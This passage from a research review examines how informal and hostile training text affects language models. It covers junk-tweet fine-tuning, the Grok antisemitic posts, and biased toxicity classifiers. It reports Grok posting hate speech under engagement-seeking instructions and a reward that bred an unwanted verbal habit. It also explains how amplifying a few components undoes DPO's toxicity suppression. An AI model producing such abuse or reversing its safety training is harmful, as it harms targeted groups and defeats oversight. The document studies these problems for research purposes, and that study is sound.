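Junk tweets did more damage when defined by engagement than when defined by quality. Training on short, popular tweets lowered accuracy on the science questions by 14.9 points compared with training on long, ignored ones. Training on low-quality tweets lowered it by 8.9 points compared with training on high-quality ones. Across the four models, junk defined by engagement also had larger effects on safety and on the undesirable personality traits.

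Training on high-quality tweets raised the safety risk score from 61.4 to 83.8, and training on low-quality tweets raised it to 84.4, only slightly more. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from training on tweets at all, whatever their quality. The team points to earlier findings that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken an assistant's safety training. Junk made more of a difference under the engagement definition, with a risk score of 88.8 against 68.0 for the long tweets.

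Length seems to explain most of that difference. When the team selected tweets by length alone, the short ones led to a risk score 28.6 points higher than the long ones. When it selected by popularity alone, the gap was only 6.4 points. On the science questions, popularity had the larger effect, with a gap of 16.6 points compared with 10 for length. The paper emphasises popularity as the better warning sign, which holds for reasoning but not for safety.

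The personality scores deserve less weight. They come from multiple-choice questions about what to do in everyday situations, and they vary erratically. When junk was defined by quality, replacing a fifth of it with high-quality tweets cut the psychopathy score from 46.1 to 9.3, well below the 25.8 for a model that had seen no junk. A real trait would be unlikely to change this way, so the scores are at best weak evidence that junk gives a model a nastier character.

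On the science questions, the model trained on short, popular tweets often answered without working through the problem first, which was a factor in 84% of its failures. It may simply have learned to be brief from thousands of very short texts. When GPT-4o-mini repeatedly pointed out what was missing, the model skipped its reasoning only about as often as the untreated model, and its accuracy largely recovered. Asking the model to criticise itself made its answers worse.

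Further training didn't fully undo the damage. The team increased the example answers from 5,000 to 50,000, or 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Compared with the untreated model, the best results were still 17.3 percentage points lower on the science questions and 9 points lower on long texts, and the risk score was still 17.4 points higher. Additional training on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text helped less. Both amounts are small by the standards of post-training, so these results don't show that the damage is permanent.

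Neither definition of junk measures slang or hostility. Popular short tweets may well be angrier than long, unpopular ones, and the quality definition mixes misinformation, advertising and brevity. The experiment is reasonable evidence that short, attention-seeking text can harm an assistant even if nobody selected it for abuse, but it can't show how much of the harm comes from abuse that happened to be in the tweets. Xing and colleagues also caution that their findings may not apply beyond Twitter, and forum threads are often much longer than tweets.

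### One register at a time

All of these experiments altered finished assistants, but Myntti and colleagues changed the register of the pretraining text. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models from scratch for 100 billion tokens, each on a different register from the HPLT v2 dataset, and tested them on nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

The model trained only on discussion forums averaged 43.1%, higher than the one trained on news, which averaged 41.8%. This suggests that casual writing doesn't make models less able, since edited news should otherwise have beaten forum threads. The models trained on instructions and on opinion averaged 44.7% each, and a model trained on the natural mix of registers averaged 45.7%. The opinion score supports the same conclusion because opinion includes blogs and reviews, although plenty of opinion writing is formal.

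Forums were less useful when added to a good mix. A mix of instructions, descriptions, opinion and narrative reached 47.2%, and adding forums lowered this to 46.4%. Training length was fixed, so adding forums also reduced the share of everything else. The model may have learned less from forum text than from the text it replaced, without the forum text being harmful in itself. The team trained one model per mix, so a difference of less than a percentage point could be partly due to chance.

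None of the nine benchmarks measures conduct. One tests reasoning about social situations, but a model can understand why someone feels hurt and still write insults. The registers differ in topic, length and probably hostility as well as style. The experiment is therefore useful evidence about ability, but it does not show whether the forum model would have been ruder than the news model. Running the RealToxicityPrompts test on both models would have been an easy way to check.

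### A verbal habit that came from a reward

A model can also develop an odd manner of speaking for reasons that have little to do with forums or memes in its training data. OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors with GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to post-training instead. ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, one of which, called "Nerdy", was meant to be playful and to avoid taking itself too seriously. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. A Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins on average as any other response:

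(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

A general trend on the internet should have affected all the personalities more evenly. OpenAI then compared outputs the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that uses rewards. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited.

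The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As creature words became more common in Nerdy outputs during training, they rose by almost the same proportion in outputs without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop helped them spread, because some of the model's own outputs went into later fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but its training began before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data.

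There is direct evidence that the reward favoured goblins, but the evidence for how the habit spread is weaker. OpenAI inferred the spread from trends that rose together and didn't describe a matching training run without the reward. Goblins are harmless, so the episode is about tone rather than toxicity, but it still shows that what a habit sounds like is an unreliable guide to its cause. Deleting fantasy forums from the pretraining corpus would have left the reward in place. People similarly blamed the Urban Dictionary for Watson's swearing, though nobody traced the swearing to it.

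### Grok and the posts it was answering

Hostile output can also come from the text a chatbot is given and its operator's instructions. On July 8, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that xAI began deleting the posts and took steps to block hate speech before Grok posted it.

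xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on an update to the software around the bot, which it said was independent of the language model itself, according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update was active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to existing posts by X users, including extremist ones. If so, Grok is not an example of a model corrupted by social media, though it may seem an obvious one.

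Willison (2025) quotes a fuller statement, in which xAI says it ran experiments and identified three instructions as responsible. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. Another told it to understand a post's "tone, context and language" and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

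Following the second instruction means matching the register of the thread. That is harmless in a thread about bicycles, but it may be dangerous in a hateful one, where it can easily mean matching the hate. xAI didn't test separately whether Grok was copying the users' slang, their hostility or both.

xAI had an interest in clearing its model, and it published no figures from its experiments. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that Grok learned partly from X posts and reports that both its training and its instructions probably played a role. The instructions and live posts may have triggered the behaviour, but Grok could only write convincing extremist posts because training had taught it what they look like. To measure the effect of training on X posts, xAI would have to give the same instructions and threads to a version of the model trained without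 those posts.

### The missing experiment

None of the comparisons that bear on informal training text changes style or hostility alone during pretraining:

| Comparison | Casual style | Hostility or other harm | Length of texts | Stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profane or polite answers | Changed, by swearing | Mostly fixed | Not controlled | Finished assistant |
| Harmful or good answers | Not measured | Changed | Not controlled | Finished assistant |
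| Junk or other tweets | Not measured | Not measured | Changed | Finished assistant |
| Forums or other registers | Changed, along with topic | Not measured | Not controlled | Pretraining |
| With or without 4chan | Changed | Changed | Changed | Pretraining |

A direct test would use four versions of the same forum threads: formal and harmless, casual and harmless, formal and hostile, and casual and hostile. The versions should match as closely as possible in topics, facts, number of posts and total tokens. Researchers would add each version to the same base corpus, pretrain several models on each mixture, and give them all identical post-training.

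Call the resulting toxicity rates *F*₀ and *C*₀ for the formal and casual harmless versions, and *F*₁ and *C*₁ for the hostile ones. The average effects of style and hostility are then

style = ½[(*C*₀ − *F*₀) + (*C*₁ − *F*₁)]

hostility = ½[(*C*₁ − *C*₀) + (*F*₁ − *F*₀)]

Suppose, for illustration, that the rates are 10% for formal harmless text, 12% for casual harmless text, 25% for formal hostile text and 40% for casual hostile text. On average, casual style adds 8.5 percentage points and hostility adds 21.5. But casual style adds only 2 points when the text is harmless and 15 when it is hostile. In this example, a developer could safely keep friendly slang, even though the average makes casual style look fairly harmful.

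Two additions would cover the other explanations. Researchers could train some models on the same posts cut into separate short texts, to test whether brevity does harm without any change in wording. They could train others on harmless threads in an odd but formal style, to test whether slang is worse than other styles an assistant wouldn't normally use. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) is a useful example because it measures style and harm separately, which shows when a model has picked up one without the other. It uses 18,447 training conversations containing harmful advice, with the assistant's answers rewritten in German, capital letters, Shakespearean English or poetry, but not in slang.

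The study would also have to measure tone, toxicity and norms separately. If a judge marked down every swear word, casual text would appear to make models worse even if it had changed only their vocabulary. People should therefore read a random sample of the outputs, not just those with the worst scores. The researchers should test the base models as well as the assistants, with prompts that look like forum threads and prompts that don't, to see whether habits learned from forum posts also appear in other kinds of writing.

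Training the models needn't be prohibitively expensive. Li and colleagues pretrained 12 models with a billion parameters each for their 4chan experiment, and training three models on each of the four versions would also make 12. Preparing the text would be harder. Some slang words are insults in themselves, and a language model asked to rewrite casual posts may remove some of the hostility along with the slang. People would have to check that the casual and formal versions are equally hostile.

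Dialect would need a separate comparison. *megasilverfist's shortform* describes a plan to extend the profanity experiment to answers written in African American English (AAE) and in the style of autistic speakers. One proposed check for AAE is whether the model's recommendations change as well as its grammar, for example whether it suggests Tyler Perry's films more often. Such a shift would mean that the model had inferred a stereotyped speaker from the dialect, even if none of its answers became hostile.

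## Can a classifier tell hostility from dialect and slang?

Almost every method described so far relies on a classifier. Developers use classifiers to choose which documents to delete, label or rewrite, and researchers use them to check whether a model has become less toxic. A classifier that mistakes dialect or slang for hostility can therefore distort both the training data and the toxicity measurements.

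Classifiers make such mistakes partly because the same word can have several uses. HateCheck, a public set of short sentences for testing hate speech classifiers, includes "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights". The first uses "queer" as a slur, and the second uses it as a reclaimed slur, one that people use for their own group with pride or affection. People also quote slurs to object to them. According to Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, the four classifiers that HateCheck's creators tested in 2021 recognised only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs as harmless. They handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs.

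In the two HateCheck sentences, the other words show what the writer means, but the text of a message isn't always enough. Sabadin and colleagues give the invented example of a 13-year-old who receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". From an unknown adult it is a warning sign of grooming, but from an older sibling it may be about a surprise present. A classifier that reads only the message has to give both the same score.

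Members of the groups concerned also disagree about reclaimed slurs. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, had 21 people label posts containing a slur their own community has reclaimed, with 100 posts each for the n-word, an anti-gay slur and "bitch". Their agreement was only slightly better than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.21 for "bitch". They disagreed even though they were probably more alike in education than their communities are, since the team recruited through networks for AI researchers. Their decisions to report a post also depended on whether they assumed its author belonged to the group. In most cases, Perspective's scores matched their answers more closely when they assumed an outsider had written the post.

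Whether a remark seems hostile also depends on who reads it. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) reports that young people find some remarks toxic when others generally consider them harmless, and that such remarks can be riskier when they come from family members.

### How Perspective defined and scored toxicity

These problems affect Perspective, a widely used tool. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to filter pretraining data in 29 of those papers and to evaluate language models in 61.

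Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make people leave a discussion. The instructions for annotators, however, let them label a comment toxic if only one of those two conditions applied. A rude joke that keeps a group of friends talking doesn't meet the public definition, but an annotator could still label it toxic, and the Perspective classifier was trained on those labels.

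The second part of the definition is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. Toxic text apparently keeps some readers engaged, so its effect on a discussion doesn't depend on the text alone.

Perspective receives a short text without information about the speaker, the target or the earlier conversation. It also scores only the first 501 characters, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation omits. If a developer submitted a long forum thread in one piece, a vicious reply further down would therefore not affect the score.

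The scores themselves are easy to misread. Jigsaw normalised them against a set of comments of which half were toxic, whereas most web text is harmless. If a score *s* were accurate for that balanced set, the odds that a text is toxic in a corpus with a toxic share of π would be roughly

odds = *s* / (1 − *s*) · π / (1 − π)

If a page scores 0.9 and 1% of the corpus is toxic, this gives odds of 1 to 11, or a chance of about 8%, that the page is toxic. The calculation is rough, because Perspective's scores may not be accurate even for balanced data. But it shows why a developer can't treat a high score as the probability that a web page is toxic.

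Perspective both flags harmless text and misses hateful text. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, tested it on datasets that were half hateful and half harmless. On one collection of short posts with explicit hate speech, it wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless ones. On ToxiGen, where much of the hatred is implicit, it wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless statements but missed 75% of the hateful ones. Like the polite pamphlet sentence quoted earlier, those hateful statements often contain no abusive words. Perspective did much better on longer news-style comments, wrongly flagging 3% of the harmless ones and missing 21% of the hateful ones, so its reliability depends heavily on the kind of text.

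Perspective was free, and in real-world tests it detected hate speech better than academic models did, though still poorly. Hartmann and colleagues also acknowledge that its faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published more about it than its competitors did about their tools. For example, Jigsaw reported in one early evaluation that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

### Retraining without notice

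Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years, which made sense because slurs and coded language change. But it gave users no version numbers to cite and announced only some of the updates.

For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The prompts hadn't changed since 2020, but the number scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% reduction, although its counts give 46%. Only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic. Some of the fall may come from fewer false alarms and some from more missed abuse, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

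Retraining Perspective also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, had stored the outputs of 37 language models together with their Perspective scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs, the share of toxic text changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place. Comparisons between methods for reducing toxicity have the same problem. Researchers often copied results from earlier papers and rescored only their own outputs, so a new method could look better simply because Perspective had become more lenient.

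Comparing toxicity rates within one paper is usually safe if the researchers scored everything at about the same time, but comparing them between papers isn't. For example, a reader can't tell which model was more abusive by comparing GPT-2's rate from 2020 with that of Welbl's unfiltered model from 2021.

### What a threshold does to two dialects

Suppose that a corpus contains 10,000 harmless and 200 toxic texts in dialect A, and the same numbers in dialect B. The two dialects are then equally toxic. Suppose also that the classifier catches toxic text equally well in both but more often mistakes harmless text in dialect B for abuse. All the numbers here are invented:

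| Threshold | Harmless texts removed, dialect A | Harmless texts removed, dialect B | Toxic texts left in, each dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 (0.5%) | 200 (2%) | 120 of 200 |
| 0.5 | 200 (2%) | 800 (8%) | 60 of 200 |
| 0.2 | 800 (8%) | 2,400 (24%) | 20 of 200 |

The filter removes more harmless text from speakers of dialect B at every threshold. Making it stricter by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches only 40 more toxic texts in dialect B and removes another 1,600 harmless ones.

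The number of texts removed is also a misleading measure of how toxic each dialect is, because it includes harmless texts as well as toxic ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removes 340 texts in dialect A and 940 in dialect B. Someone who looked only at these totals might conclude that dialect B is almost three times as toxic.

A developer could use a threshold of 0.5 for dialect A and 0.8 for dialect B, which would remove 200 harmless texts from each. But this would leave 120 toxic texts in dialect B and only 60 in dialect A. Sabadin and colleagues likewise point out that making a moderation system less sensitive to a dialect gives its speakers less protection from abuse. Separate thresholds would also require a dialect classifier, and the one researchers normally use for African American English (AAE) makes many mistakes. To remove more abuse and keep more harmless text, the developer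 needs a classifier that separates the two better.

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found a similar pattern after running toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, on 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard English, a ratio the paper reports as 1.8. For "identity hate", the AAE average was 8.8 times as high. But the median toxicity score for AAE was about 0.05, so most of those tweets scored low and a minority with high scores raised the average. The classifier flagged a larger share of AAE tweets than standard English tweets at every threshold except the extremes.

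Ghimire treats all flagged tweets as false positives, but nobody had checked whether they were harmless. The tweets in the two groups also differed in content, and another model had assigned their dialects. The test therefore shows a large difference in scores, but not how much of it is error. Comparing pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in each dialect, would measure that better.

### When one tool labels, filters and grades

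Classifier errors are harder to notice when researchers use the same tool at several stages. Hartmann and colleagues describe a cycle in which Perspective supplied toxicity labels for training data, filtered the corpora for language models and then scored the models' output. If Perspective misjudges a harmless way of speaking when labelling the data, it will probably make the same mistake when scoring the output.

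The invented dialects show how this can turn an error into an apparent success. Let τ be the true share of toxic text in a model's output, *c* the share of toxic text that the classifier catches, and *f* its false-positive rate. The measured toxicity is then

measured rate = τ*c* + (1 − τ)*f*

Suppose a model writes half its text in dialect A and half in dialect B, and 2% of its output in each is toxic. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches 70% of the toxic text but also wrongly flags 2% of the non-toxic text in dialect A and 8% in dialect B, so it marks 6.3% of all output as toxic. If filtering makes the model stop writing dialect B, the measured rate falls by almost half, to 3.4%, while the true rate stays at 2%.

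Researchers can detect such errors by adding a final check that doesn't rely on the same classifier. Welbl and colleagues used human raters, and Coalson and colleagues used a second classifier. A second classifier is a weaker check if it was trained on similar labels, because it may make the same mistakes as the first.

### After Perspective

Perspective will stop working after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw isn't offering users direct help with moving to another service.

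Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so that researchers will still have scores to compare against when they can no longer produce new ones. They also asked Jigsaw to release the different versions of the model and the annotation guidelines, because outsiders can't otherwise find out why it scored African American English so harshly.

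The obvious replacements for Perspective share some of its faults. Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it uses much the same idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Guard models, which are language models trained to check text against a safety policy, let the user write the definition of harm. The definition is therefore visible, but two researchers who use different prompts may measure different things.

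### Attempts to repair the classifiers

The bias against AAE comes largely from the labels that annotators gave to tweets. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) investigated which features of AAE trigger it. They trained classifiers on two collections of labelled tweets, then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words of similar meaning. This cut the share of tweets that the classifiers marked as hateful, abusive or offensive by roughly 20% to 30%. The four kinds of AAE grammar they examined seemed to make little difference.

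Much of the apparent bias against a dialect may therefore be bias against words its speakers use casually, such as "ass" as an intensifier. But most of the flags remained after the swear words were removed, and the study doesn't fully explain them.

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tried to remove the bias without collecting new human labels. One method trained the classifier together with a simple model whose only input was the tweet's estimated dialect. The simple model accounted for whatever dialect alone could predict, so training pushed the main classifier less toward using dialect. The team then discarded the simple model. Another method kept only the third of the training tweets that were hardest for a classifier, on the theory that classifiers learn shortcuts from easy examples.

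For its third method, the team used GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets that annotators had labelled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, the team relabelled the original tweet as harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets. One example asked people to retweet "if you fuck with this", which GPT-3 correctly translated as asking them to retweet if they liked it.

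The table shows how often each resulting classifier flagged harmless AAE tweets, and how often it flagged unlabelled tweets from users who had reported their race:

| Method | Harmless AAE tweets | All tweets by African American users | All tweets by white users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Training against dialect cues | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Only the hardest examples | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
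| Changed labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Changing the labels worked best, but the classifier still flagged African American users about 1.5 times as often as white users, down from 1.7 times. That comparison assumes both groups write equally toxic tweets on average. The method using the hardest examples reduced errors on tweets in African American English but slightly widened the relative gap between the two groups of users.

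Zhou and colleagues presented the relabelling as a demonstration and warned against using it in practice. GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE, and a translation that softened a real insult would have led the team to mark abuse as harmless. Three of the authors checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% on average. The test labels contained the same kind of bias, so the error rates in the first column aren't fully reliable.

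In a separate experiment, the team trained a classifier to rely less on swear words. False positives on tweets with swearing fell from 65% to 44%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. Some of that loss may reflect biased test labels that treated swearing as toxic. But swear words are useful evidence of hostility, and a classifier that doesn't use them has to interpret the rest of the sentence more accurately.

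### Language models as judges

Large language models should be better at this because they have learned much more about how people use words, but the first results were mixed. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) had three small models rate statements in 60 language varieties, most of them produced by translation software or rules for imitating dialects. The models' accuracy changed little between a standard language and its dialects, which gave them an average consistency score of 96%. But their ratings matched people's only 49% of the time. Consistency alone isn't enough, because a model can be equally inaccurate across dialects.

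Current models do far better than the 2021 classifiers on clear sentences. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models from Chinese developers on HateCheck in September 2026. Each model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, was above 95%. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so its sentences may have been in the models' training data.

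Many of the remaining mistakes involve unusual uses of hostile words. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 13 harmless sentences about Black people, eight of which contained reclaimed slurs. MiniMax M3.1 Flash misclassified 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to challenge it. In some of its explanations, it identified the quotation but still classified the quoted words as hateful, so those mistakes didn't come from missing context.

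High average accuracy can also hide missed abuse. Hy4 Preview classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Its miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for hateful sentences about women than for otherwise identical sentences about other groups. Giving it a definition of hate speech that explicitly covered sex didn't close the gap.

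Real posts with reclaimed slurs are much harder to classify. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models and four moderation systems on the 300 posts that community members had labelled. Some systems classified each slur as reclaimed or derogatory. For the others, the researchers inferred the classification from whether the system flagged the post. Agreement with the majority of the labellers ranged from slightly worse than chance to modestly better (a Cohen's kappa of −0.10 to 0.30), and was lowest for the n-word. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

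These results don't prove that current models are no better than chance at the task. The general models were older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and WildGuard is a tool for checking chatbot conversations, not social media posts. The community members who labelled the posts barely agreed with one another about the n-word, so even a well-informed person would often disagree with the majority. They also had to assume that the author belonged to the group, whereas WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3 classified the text without that assumption.

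Giving the models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use helped some of them but made Llama 3.1 and another model worse. The F1 score of ShieldGemma, a guard model, for recognising reclaimed slurs rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when its policy allowed reclaimed language. But its toxicity scores fell for both derogatory and reclaimed posts, so much of the gain looks like the effect of a more lenient threshold.

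A classifier that allows for reclaimed slurs can miss real hostility. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a classifier built to recognise reclaimed slurs in tweets. It mistook some openly hostile Italian tweets for reclaimed language, including one that hoped the coronavirus would clear out gay people. Its developers suspect that the training data contained too few hostile uses of some slurs.

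None of these tests measures how often a current language model flags harmless AAE. Studies of reward models provide indirect evidence. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences less accurately on AAE than on White Mainstream English, by 4% on average, and often preferred the latter. Yang's 2026 tests, described earlier, found preferences that varied with the topic. Neither study measures toxicity judgements, so the false-positive rate for AAE remains an important gap.

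Better results in English may not extend to other languages. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that makes moderation software, tested five open systems in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than individual native speakers at separating harmful from harmless sentences. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters.

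### New slang

A model can't have learned slang that people invented after its training. *Understanding Gen Alpha Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 on 100 recent expressions used by people born from 2010 onwards. The phrase "let him cook", for instance, can be encouraging or mocking.

404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don't Understand 'Let Him Cook'* reports that young people scored 98% for knowing what an expression meant, 96% for understanding how context changed its meaning and 92% for recognising safety risks. Parents scored 68%, 42% and 35%, and professional moderators did only slightly better. The four language models scored about the same as the parents. The young people had an advantage, since Mehta, who was about to start ninth grade, had collected the expressions with 24 friends. The models are also old now, but newer ones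 will have the same difficulty with newer slang.

One remedy is to let a language model look up unfamiliar expressions. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) applies this to new Chinese slang, because moderation systems need current knowledge but frequent retraining is impractical. Filtering a training corpus is easier in one respect, because a developer may filter a post years later, when dictionaries have explained its slang, while a moderator has to judge a new expression at once. But looking up words for billions of documents would be expensive. Developers more often have a large model label a sample and train a smaller classifier on the labels, as Maini and colleagues did, and the classifier can learn the large model's mistakes.

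### Errors that better classifiers can't fix

Better classifiers should keep reducing errors when the text alone shows whether it is hostile. Such text includes harmless AAE grammar, friendly swearing, names of minority groups, quotations clearly presented as quotations, and contempt in polite prose. Better labels and more capable models both help, but the missed abuse of women and the flagged quotations show that they don't fix every error.

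If people use exactly the same text in both friendly and hostile ways, no classifier can get every case right from the text alone. Let *q* be the share of uses that are hostile. The lowest possible error rate is then

min(*q*, 1 − *q*)

If 30% of the uses of a phrase are hostile, a classifier that always keeps the text is wrong 30% of the time, and one that always deletes it is wrong 70% of the time. More training can't bring the error below 30% without information from outside the text.

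A corpus contains some of that information, because a forum page includes the replies before and after a comment, and its address often names the forum. A filter that processed whole threads could detect that two regulars always insult each other cheerfully. It would still rarely have information about who the speakers are, which is what matters most for reclaimed slurs. Hartmann and colleagues want Perspective's successors to accept information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation. They acknowledge that this would mean holding more personal data about people who are already vulnerable to abuse.

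Even full context wouldn't settle cases on which informed people disagree. For these cases, Hartmann and colleagues propose a score that reflects how many people would call a text toxic, rather than the classifier's confidence. A developer could then delete only text that nearly everyone considers hostile. This would preserve more reclaimed and dialect speech, but also keep abuse that only the people it targets recognise.

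## Does later training remove what was learned, or cover it?

Developers who keep hostile text in the corpus rely on post-training to stop the model from imitating it. If an accurate classifier then finds less toxicity, the training has worked on the prompts they tested. But the model may have lost the ability to write abuse, may still have it and rarely use it, or may behave well only when a prompt is openly about a sensitive subject. Different tests separate these outcomes:

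| What happened to the behaviour | Direct questions | Indirect questions | After a small change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | Absent | Absent | Still absent |
| Suppressed | Absent | Mostly absent | Returns |
| Changed only where it is overt | Absent | Present | Not needed to reveal it |

Researchers can test whether later training removed a behaviour or only covered it by asking about the subject indirectly, without naming it. They can also make a small change to the model, such as adjusting its internals or briefly training it further, and see whether the behaviour returns. No test can prove erasure, because a better test might bring the behaviour back. A practical standard is that the model should relearn the behaviour no faster than a model that never learned it.

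### How preference training bypassed toxic components

Much of the evidence for suppression goes back to an experiment on a small model. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of GPT-2 medium before and after DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

Each of the model's 24 layers contains a block with 4,096 pairs of vectors, a key *k* and a value *v* in each pair. If *x* is the model's internal representation of the text so far, the block adds this sum to it:

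Σ *f*(*x* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

The function *f* gives roughly zero for negative numbers and roughly the number itself for larger positive ones. Each key therefore controls how much of its value the block adds, and each value makes some words more likely to come next and others less likely.

To find the values that promote abuse, the team trained a probe on about 560,000 comments labelled toxic or harmless, then looked for values that pointed in a similar direction to the probe. One promoted "garbage", "trash" and several swear words, and another promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting the first value from the model's last layer lowered the average Perspective score on 1,199 especially provocative openings from 0.45 to 0.31, so that value did contribute to the abuse.

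For DPO, the team made 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia, each with one harmless and one toxic version. DPO minimises

−log σ(β log *P* − β log *N*)

Here *P* is the probability of the harmless continuation divided by its probability in the original model, and *N* is the same ratio for the toxic one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a given change in these ratios affects the loss. The loss falls when harmless continuations gain probability relative to toxic ones.

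After training on about 6,000 pairs, the average toxicity score dropped to 0.21, while perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. When prompted with the single word "Holy", the original model ranked a swear word as the most likely next word. The trained model ranked "cow" first, but the swear word was still in its top five.

DPO had left the toxic values almost unchanged. All the model's weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals. Tiny adjustments to many components in earlier layers had together moved *x* away from the toxic keys, so the model added much less of the toxic values.

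Suppose that *x* · *k* is 2 for an insulting opening. GPT-2's version of *f* then gives a multiplier of 1.95, so the block adds almost twice the toxic value *v*. If training shifts *x* so that *x* · *k* is 0.2, the multiplier falls to 0.12, although *k* and *v* haven't changed. Multiplying *k* by 10 would return the multiplier to 1.95.

Lee and colleagues amplified just seven keys in the trained model. Its average toxicity score rose to 0.46, slightly above the original model's, and its perplexity stayed the same. This shows that the ability to write abuse survived the training, but it doesn't prove that the model returned to its old state. Lee and colleagues didn't amplify the same keys in the original model for comparison, and it might have become more toxic still.

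The explanation was incomplete. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested it on several models by giving the toxic components of each original model the activations they have after DPO, and leaving everything else unchanged. Depending on the model, this reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, so most of DPO's effect must come from changes elsewhere. Reactivating a few toxic components might not undo DPO in these models as it did in GPT-2, but that doesn't mean DPO erased anything.

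Coalson and colleagues' test of a Pythia model also points to suppression, since toxic words were about as probable after DPO as before it in all but the last few layers. DPO probably also suppressed the toxicity in Li and colleagues' 4chan models, which it made more polite than the model trained on clean text. Anyone who can change such a model's weights may be able to bring the abuse back, though someone who only types prompts would find it harder.

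### Covert prejudice against a dialect

Post-training can also change what a model writes about a group without changing how it judges members of that group. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* by adapting the matched guise, a technique from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' characters.

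For language models, the team used 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE) and translations of them into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The team put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of the same adjective:

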